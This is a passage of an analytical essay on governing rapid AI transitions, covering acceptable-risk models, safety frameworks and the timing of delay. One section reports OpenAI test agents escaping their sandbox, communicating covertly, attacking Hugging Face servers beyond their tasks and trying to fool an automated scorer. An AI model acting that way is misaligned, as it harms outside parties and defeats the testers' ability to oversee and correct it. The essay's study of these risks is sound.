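# Institutional Conditions for Safe Passage Through Rapid Technological Transitions

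## Rapid technological transitions and why institutions affect their risk

A rapid technological transition is a period in which a technology changes what people and states can do faster than laws and institutions normally adapt. Artificial intelligence is the current case. Transformative AI is AI of any kind that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

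Institutions are the lasting rules and organizations through which people make and carry out collective decisions. They include legislatures, courts, regulators and treaties, as well as company boards and industry standards. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) takes a similarly broad view of governance, including norms and arrangements that come from technology firms, investors and NGOs. This breadth matters for AI because private companies make most of the decisions about training and testing the most capable systems.

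Some lag between technology and law is ordinary. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses the established term "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a rough test for when the lag becomes dangerous. If labor markets, schools and law adapt within years, AI continues the historical pattern, but if AI overwhelms them within months, a break with that pattern becomes more likely. Makrehchi points out that societies eventually absorbed printing, industrialization, nuclear weapons and the internet into new norms and institutions. However, only a civilization that survived its transitions can compile such a list, so the list is weak evidence about a technology that might end civilization.

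### Two kinds of risk, and what institutions do to them

Transition risk is the chance that the transition itself causes a catastrophe. People face it once, whenever the transition happens, and preparation may reduce it. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or disaster that people face while the transition is delayed, and it adds up the longer they wait. For example, someone with a 1 percent chance of dying each year has just under a 10 percent chance of dying during a ten-year delay. If the technology would have brought a cure, that risk is part of the harm of delaying.

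Bostrom and colleagues show how much a person's preferred timing for the transition depends on what that person values. They suppose that very advanced AI could soon lead to medicine that removes the limits on human lifespan. People who care a great deal about their own long-term survival would then have a reason to want the transition early enough to benefit. People who give little weight to distant years of life might prefer to postpone it until they are close to death, because its arrival may temporarily increase danger.

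The risk of a technological transition depends on the rules developers work under as well as on the technology itself. Developers who race to be first may spend less on safety research, refuse to take time to install and test controls, and avoid any control method that makes their product slower or more expensive. Bostrom and colleagues count this race among the main ways a failure to coordinate could become catastrophic. A rule that binds every competitor weakens the incentive to neglect safety, because developers no longer lose their place by being careful.

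Institutions can also make matters worse. According to the same paper, governments may rush through ill-conceived regulation, and good regulation may go out of date. The paper describes the danger as greater internationally, where norms and treaties typically take years or decades. But governments already have something to build on. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on global AI governance, notes that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall under some jurisdiction, unlike spaceflight or the early internet.

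### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England. His dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. Before a technology is widely used, people can change it cheaply but cannot tell what it will do. In his words, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the technology's effects are clear, firms have invested in it and other systems depend on it, so change is slow and expensive.

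AI policy has already faced the problem of writing rules before the risks are well understood. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company thought future models might help make biological weapons or misbehave on their own, but could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Laws written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure rules, and only in June 2026 called for binding tests that could block a model's release. This is an interested party's account, since a developer has commercial reasons to prefer disclosure to binding rules. But the uncertainty was real, and a regulator with no stake in the outcome would have faced it too.

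Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to address it: keeping regulation flexible enough to change as evidence emerges, or studying early which futures a technology might bring and which rules people would accept in them. Flexible rules help only if the regulator can still enforce a change after the technology has spread.

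*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for intervening can weaken even as information improves. Border closures do most good at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least, and may achieve little once the disease is everywhere. On this view, waiting for full information is itself risky. The analogy is imperfect because health officials can learn from earlier epidemics, while a new technology may have no comparable precedent. But it shows why rapid transitions are especially hard to govern. The period when officials know enough to act well and can still easily change the technology's course may be shorter than the time a legislature needs to pass a law.

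### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gives two reasons for thinking that the period is closing: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Amodei concludes that developers should slow the advance of capabilities.

The most direct evidence on AI-assisted research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*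 (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if one includes models from other labs. Outsiders cannot check much of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra is a METR researcher who took no part in the assessment. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

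- A model's capability depends on the computing power spent on training, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, improvements in method must come about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding those improvements takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labor.
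- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess for the labor gain needed today is therefore about tenfold.

If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in all areas). All of this depends on the doubling. If the starting point is instead the low estimate of 1.1, the first two steps imply a labor gain of well under twofold.

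Other evidence points to more limited progress. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers "no" based on early results from a test called InnovationEval, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly. These findings are compatible with METR's, since a tool can make researchers much faster without replacing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places the greater danger at a later stage, when AI systems fully build their own successors and people might lose control of them, but faster research alone already leaves institutions less time to respond.

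### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, and OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals to measure what they could do. The test environment gave them no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026), but they got out of it through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages.

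*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had assigned it as a target, and in their logged reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their tasks. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a cyber operation by a language model.

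OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This is more serious than stealing answers, which spoils only one test, because an agent that learns to deceive its examiner undermines people's means of noticing other problems.

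The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. The weeks before the attack are more troubling institutionally. Around the end of May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. So OpenAI had relevant information before the attack but no reliable practice for stopping the test in response.

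People disagree about how far to extrapolate from this. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater capabilities could take over the entire internet. This is a forecast from the head of a competing company, though that company admits to similar, milder incidents of its own. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra makes the narrower claim that securing test environments is a losing battle if each generation of agents is better at finding holes and just as motivated to look for them. Cotra proposes common rules, enforced uniformly on all developers.

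### The argument for relying on institutions

A call for common rules assumes that somebody can make them work. Spelled out, the argument for relying on institutions during a rapid transition has five premises:

1. Institutions can see the danger.
2. They have the authority to run the risk on behalf of the people who bear it.
3. They answer for their choices to someone who can question and penalize them.
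4. They can act in time.
5. They can bind rivals, so that one party's restraint does not simply hand the lead to another.

The conclusion is that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Hugging Face case illustrates these premises. OpenAI's staff saw warnings that outsiders did not. Hugging Face and its users never agreed to bear the risk of the test. The independent investigators worked at OpenAI's invitation, within dates that OpenAI set, and OpenAI could redact what they published, although Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. The attack started on July 11 and was winding down on July 12, far too quickly for any public body to intervene. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so a halt at one company would have left the practice in place elsewhere.

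Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion does not follow directly, because the premises describe what institutions can do and the conclusion is about how much danger remains. A government could recognize a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, hold a clear mandate, answer to its voters, act promptly, bring its rivals into a treaty, and still decide to take the risk. Someone who thinks proper authorization makes a risk acceptable will accept the conclusion. Anyone else needs a further premise, that institutions will use their abilities to reduce the risk below a stated level. The premises can also conflict, since consulting the public takes time that the fourth premise may not allow.

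### An early list of conditions

Bostrom and colleagues drew up a longer and more general list in a paper whose first version dates from 2016. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence might arrive this century, and ask how that would change what makes a policy good. They propose twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, in four groups.

| Group | Concern | Desiderata |
|---|---|---|
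| Efficiency | How large the total benefit is | Expeditious progress; AI safety; conditional stabilization (drastic measures are available if a failure to coordinate would otherwise be catastrophic); non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Who receives wealth and power | Universal benefit; epsilon-magnanimity (widely acceptable values get at least a tiny share of vast resources); continuity |
| Population | The creation of new beings, especially digital minds | Prevention of mistreatment of sentient digital minds; population policy |
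| Process | How people decide | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

The method behind the list is what they call a "vector field" approach. They ask which way policy should move from wherever a person already stands, rather than defending one political theory. Suppose someone gives economic equality an emphasis X under present conditions. Special circumstances Y, such as an enormous and sudden growth in wealth, should lead that person to a new emphasis, f<sub>Y</sub>(X). A libertarian and a socialist start from different values of X and may end at different points, but if f<sub>Y</sub> has a simple form, such as adding something to every starting value, both have reason to move the same way. They concede that the approach fails where no such pattern exists, because f<sub>Y</sub> is then only a lookup table with a separate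 entry for each ideology.

The argument for universal benefit is an example of the method. Everyone alive during the transition would bear some of its risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Anyone who gives any weight to fairness should therefore want her to share in the gains, and should want this more than if the technology endangered only its users.

Several of the five premises have a counterpart in the list. Speed and decisiveness corresponds to acting in time, though the paper also allows for slowing development instead, until slower procedures can cope. Conditional stabilization addresses rivals, but its examples include intensive global surveillance and a single world decision-maker, and either would be hard to reconcile with the paper's own preference for keeping power widely spread.

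Bostrom and colleagues discuss consent and accountability as principles that advanced AI could undermine, for instance through a system able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and they ask for governance that can adapt such norms. However, they include neither principle among their twelve desiderata. They also do not rank the desiderata or say how much of each is enough. A government that accepts the whole list has reason to give safety more weight than it does today, but the list does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

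## Acceptable risk

An acceptable risk is a level of risk that a stated standard permits, given the benefits, the alternatives and who bears the harm. That level cannot be zero, because even crossing a street carries some risk of death. Limits on the chance that advanced AI kills everyone range from about one in a million to 97 percent, depending on the standard.

### Expected deaths

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. A sensible passenger would refuse, but would not object to a maneuver with a fatal risk of 10<sup>−30</sup>. Häggström concludes that the limit of acceptable risk must lie somewhere in between, and asks where it lies for the release of a new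 AI model.

The simplest way to assess a risk is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers a great many for a single product. But he does not treat the result as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. If one also counts the people who would never be born, conservatively estimated at 10<sup>16</sup>, the same risk amounts to 10 billion expected lives lost. Some larger estimates, which assume that humanity colonizes space or runs minds on computers, turn even a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup> into trillions of expected deaths. On that basis, nobody could justify crossing a street, because a chance encounter there might conceivably set off a world war.

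A count of the deaths that AI might cause also leaves out the deaths it might prevent. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 8,000 roughly every 68 minutes. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, leaving future generations aside. A release would save more lives than that in expectation if it brought forward, even by a few hours, a technology that prevented most of those daily deaths.

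### Life expectancy

Bostrom, the philosopher who led the work on the twelve desiderata, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die during surgery, but the disease will be fatal if nobody operates. Everyone alive is in a similar position, because aging will kill them if nothing else does. Bostrom therefore asks whether superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people alive today.

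His basic calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it:

- Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average.
- With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
- Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

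At a risk of 97 percent, each person has a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years. That averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise expect. If success added only 20 years to those 40, the condition for accepting a risk x would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the tolerable risk would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom also gives a general version that allows for changes in the quality of life:

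x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> m<sub>0</sub>)

Here m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. If success made life twice as good in addition to adding 20 years, the limit would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching now is no better than never launching. It does not show that anyone should launch at a risk of 90 percent, or even 10 percent, if waiting would make the launch safer. Bostrom models waiting separately. The inequality also counts a small chance of living 1,400 years as equal to a secure 40 years whenever the averages match, though many people would prefer the secure 40. Bostrom reports that high risks often remain worth taking even if each extra year of life matters less than the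 one before.

### Häggström's case against Bostrom's standpoint

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He states this restriction openly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In the 2026 reply *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects strongly to the restriction and calls Bostrom's statement of it a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and then, if anyone protests, answer that he was only working out what one viewpoint implies.

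The charge of evasion does not affect the arithmetic, but the restriction limits what the surgery analogy can show. Each person has a fatal condition, but humanity does not, since new people replace those who die. For someone who cares whether humanity continues, the operation endangers a patient who might otherwise live for a very long time. Häggström recalls that Bostrom himself, in a 2013 paper, valued cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. That figure follows from assuming 10<sup>16</sup> future people, since 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> is 100 million.

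Häggström also argues that Bostrom measures the wrong thing even for people alive today. Bostrom mostly counts years of life and their quality, but people also care about other things, including what happens after they die. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He offers no survey to support this, and people's answers might change if they took the prospect of a cure for aging seriously. But a defender of the 97 percent figure would then have to say that most people are mistaken about what they want, which Häggström regards as paternalism. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, a separate requirement that even a small risk might fail to meet.

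### Social welfare: Jones's model

Economists often judge a policy by adding up everyone's well-being, or utility. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses this approach to ask when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), sets out two models.

Both depend on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones measures it with the parameter γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can rise without limit. When γ is above 1, utility stays below a fixed ceiling however much people consume.

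In the simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society should continue using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. This multiple rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further consumption. If γ is 1, the multiple reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years of AI use and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it reaches ten after consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk.

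If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones chose both risk figures for illustration, and nobody knows the true risk well enough to say which is closer.

The richer model replaces the yearly risk with a one-off risk at the moment of adoption, which is closer to transition risk. Society should adopt AI if the risk is below a cutoff:

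cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with successful AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
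|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", so a ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the benefit of longer life. The calculation is close to Bostrom's. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the 1 percent death rate, so a life without AI is worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate to 0.5 percent raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A person who cared only about these years would accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, so nearly all of the 26.5 percent in the table comes from longer life.

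Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on what AI does. If AI only makes people richer, less discounting lowers the cutoff from 7 to 3 percent in the infinite-consumption case with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. This increase depends on adding up welfare over a future population that grows as people live longer.

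Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each individual faces the same risk either way. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse will want lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

A risk below Jones's cutoff may still be higher than it needs to be, so a government that accepted the cutoff and spent nothing on safety would be misusing his work. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, this could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even giving no weight to future generations.

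### Fairness to the people exposed

Bostrom's 40 years is an average, so a risk that is acceptable on average can still leave some people worse off. Suppose again that success adds 20 years to everyone's life. By the same inequality, someone with 10 years left gains from a launch at any risk below 67 percent, but a child with 70 years left gains only if the risk is below 22 percent. A launch at 33 percent would leave average life expectancy unchanged because older people would gain what younger people lost. If fairness requires that every exposed group can expect to benefit, the limit is the child's 22 percent. If success brings 1,400 years, the conflict almost disappears, because even the child's limit is then 95 percent.

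These figures assume that the new treatments reach everyone. A person who never receives them gains no years of life from success, so by this standard she should accept no risk. Whether a given risk is fair therefore depends partly on the institutions that distribute the benefits. Improving them could make a risk fairer without making the technology safer.

Acceptable risk also depends on wealth. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people, so they would rationally take larger gambles for it. A single worldwide limit on risk will therefore be too high for some people and too low for others, even if everyone agrees on the facts. But in the model, everyone's consumption grows at the average rate, which is not true of real economies, so the result does not imply that poor people should welcome the gamble.

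### Fixed limits in nuclear power and aviation

Safety regulators usually set a maximum risk in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

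A fixed upper limit protects people against optimistic claims about benefits. A company cannot win permission for a dangerous reactor by promising very cheap electricity, whereas under Bostrom's inequality a developer could justify a higher risk by predicting a longer life after success. But a fixed limit leaves out what people lose if the technology never arrives. ALARP softens this by letting regulators consider the cost of further precautions, though only once the risk is below the maximum.

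Applying the nuclear figures to AI might not be cautious, because an accident at one plant can kill only some people, while the AI catastrophe in question would kill everyone at once. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 to all 8 billion people means 800,000 expected deaths a year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million means 8,000 expected deaths a year, the figure that troubled Häggström.

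A legal limit on risk, such as one in a million, would also be hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because no one could reliably tell whether a given system complied. Nuclear engineers break a possible accident down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains that this works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and researchers do not yet agree on the best way to model its risks.

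### The Faust parameter and accumulating risk

Some people state the highest risk they would personally accept. Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed the term "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023). It means the greatest chance of existential catastrophe that someone would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

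Aaronson did not mean this as a forecast, though many readers took it as one. He made that clear in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he separately estimated a chance of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He later joked, in *On being wrong about AI*, that he had reached this figure by taking the geometric mean of 50 percent, which his most worried friends thought sane, and 0.1 percent, which his other friends thought sane. The risk a person will accept differs from the risk they expect, and a decision requires both.

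Häggström points out that a Faust parameter is dangerous as a rule for individual releases. If OpenAI may take a 2 percent risk with one model, it can presumably take the same risk with the next, and so can its competitors. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98<sup>n</sup>. After 35 releases this falls to 49.3 percent, so extinction is more likely than survival even though every developer has obeyed the limit.

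The independence assumption may be too pessimistic. If the danger comes from one flaw that all the models share, surviving the early releases is some evidence that the later ones are safe too. But more capable models can bring new dangers, in which case past survival is less reassuring. A safer rule would limit the combined risk of all releases. Keeping it to 2 percent across 35 independent releases would limit each one to about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700. Someone would then have to divide this allowance among competing companies and countries, which no developer can do alone.

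### The Trinity test

The Manhattan Project is a precedent for going ahead despite a possible risk to everyone. Its physicists considered whether the first nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, but because so much was at stake, three of them examined the question more closely. According to Häggström, they concluded in their report that ignition was very unlikely, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments made further work "highly desirable". The project detonated the bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945.

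The report Häggström quotes is dated 1946, so the people who approved the test cannot have read that version beforehand. Still, if its authors wanted further work a year later, the question was not fully settled at the time of the test. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the good outcome does not show whether the decision was well judged or lucky. That depends on how strong the physicists' arguments already were in 1945.

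Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. In its technical report, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own. It called for further research on these risks but released the model anyway. The Manhattan Project's physicists had a single, well-defined question that they could answer by calculation, whereas OpenAI had to judge the behavior of a system that nobody fully understood. However, GPT-4 was also far too weak for a catastrophe to be likely.

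### What frontier developers do

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted mostly from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 percent. None of the companies stated the highest probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity, or documented how it had decided what to tolerate. OpenAI, for example, counted a harm as severe if it killed or seriously injured thousands of people or caused economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such a harm it would accept.

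Most frontier developers use capability thresholds instead. A company names a dangerous ability, tests for it and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it speeds up AI research so much that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Such thresholds are useful because a company can test for an ability more easily than it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But the same ability may be much more or less dangerous depending on who can use the model and how well society can defend itself. A company that promises "sufficient" safeguards has also decided how much risk is tolerable without saying how much.

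Some developers have revised their frameworks since that assessment, but in April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as the usual practice, often without a safety margin for testing errors. They also found that companies generally judge each kind of risk separately. If a model poses ten independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring is nearly 10 percent, so the model could pass every check and still be unacceptable overall.

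Developers also increasingly rely on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already developed a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements. This is reasonable for one company, since holding back a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, the increases compound. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, twelve releases can more than triple the risk, although no single increase looks alarming. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect and note that developers use different baselines. Some compare a model with human experts, others with their own previous model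 or a competitor's.

Laws have begun to refer to these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to set criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin. Jackson and colleagues observe that both largely leave open how developers should assess the risk. Vague promises are hard to enforce, so a company makes itself easier to fine by writing more precise ones.

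### Who sets the limit, and who must prove what

Choosing a risk limit and showing that a system meets it are different tasks, and there are good reasons to give them to different people. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The case for a public limit is at least as strong for AI. Developers know their models best, but they have no special expertise in whether future generations count or how much a longer life is worth, and they profit from a lenient limit.

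Häggström wants the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would have to show convincingly before release that the risk is small. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, a personal judgment that others dispute. But his rule does not depend on that number, because developers hold most of the evidence and the people they expose to the risk cannot run the tests themselves.

Aaronson gives a reason for caution about such rules. In his account, activists of the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear power so expensive that societies burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause climate change. People who demand proof that a new technology is safe may forget to demand the same of whatever they use in its place. Bostrom makes a similar point about life without advanced AI, citing a figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

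When nobody can estimate a risk well, the burden of proof may decide the outcome. If the Manhattan Project had required its physicists to settle every doubt about whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, it would have delayed the Trinity test without preventing a catastrophe, because ignition was impossible. If it had required proof of danger before stopping, it would have gone ahead with the test even if ignition had been possible.

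For AI, a strict burden of proof might be impossible to meet with present methods. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a sufficiently capable model may deceive its testers, much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to fool their scorer. A regulator that demands proof of safety therefore has to say in advance what evidence would be enough, or its rule is in effect a ban. The best argument for a strict burden is that people can reverse a mistaken delay but not an extinction, although the delay is also irreversible for those who die during it.

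## When slowing down lowers the risk

Slowing down lowers the total risk if people use the extra time to make the transition safer, and do so faster than background risk builds up. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on what researchers do with it and on what exactly slows down. People use the phrase for four different measures:

- A ban forbids anyone to build systems above some level of capability and has no fixed end.
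- A pause stops the advance of capabilities for a limited time.
- Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping them.
- A delay before deployment lets a developer finish a system but not yet put it to use.

### The basic trade-off

Suppose a government can choose how many years, T, to wait before launching a system that might kill everyone. Let h be the background risk of death per year, P<sub>0</sub> the transition risk if the launch happens today, and k the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The chance that a given person survives both the wait and the launch is

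e<sup>−hT</sup> × (1 − P<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−kT</sup>)

The first factor is the chance of living through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor at the proportional rate h. It raises the second at the rate kP/(1 − P), where P is the transition risk that remains. The best moment to launch comes when the two rates are equal, which happens when

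P = h / (h + k), or T = (1/k) × ln[P<sub>0</sub>(h + k)/h]

If P<sub>0</sub> is already below h/(h + k), waiting does more harm than good.

This example uses h = 2.5 percent, which matches Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years of life, and two invented values, P<sub>0</sub> = 20 percent and k = 30 percent. The best wait is 3.2 years, by which time the transition risk has fallen to 7.7 percent. A person's chance of surviving rises from 80 percent with an immediate launch to about 85 percent with the wait.

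Now suppose institutions waste half the time, for example on paperwork that makes no system safer, so k is only 15 percent. The best wait shrinks to 2.2 years, and the risk at launch is 14.3 percent. The chance of surviving is 81 percent, so the waste removes about four-fifths of the benefit of waiting. If k fell below 10 percent, there would be no reason to wait.

The best wait also depends on whose survival counts. A background risk of 2.5 percent is mostly ordinary deaths from age and disease. Someone who cares only about whether humanity continues would count only the dangers that could end it. If those dangers came to 0.1 percent a year (another invented figure), the best wait with k at 30 percent would be nearly 14 years, and the risk at launch would be 0.3 percent. So the side someone takes in the dispute between Bostrom and Häggström over future generations can change the best wait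 by a decade.

### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom uses a fuller model that also counts the years people live while they wait and the small risk of death that remains after a successful launch. (He credits an earlier, minimal version to Binder.) These are some of his results:

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
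|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When the starting risk is 50 percent, the wait is longest if research progresses at a moderate pace. Researchers soon finish their work if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

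Modest changes in values can overturn these results. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, because the centuries that a successful launch would add then count for much less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait returns to zero. Such a table is not a sound basis for choosing a launch date, but readers can use it to see which disagreements matter.

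### Pausing late

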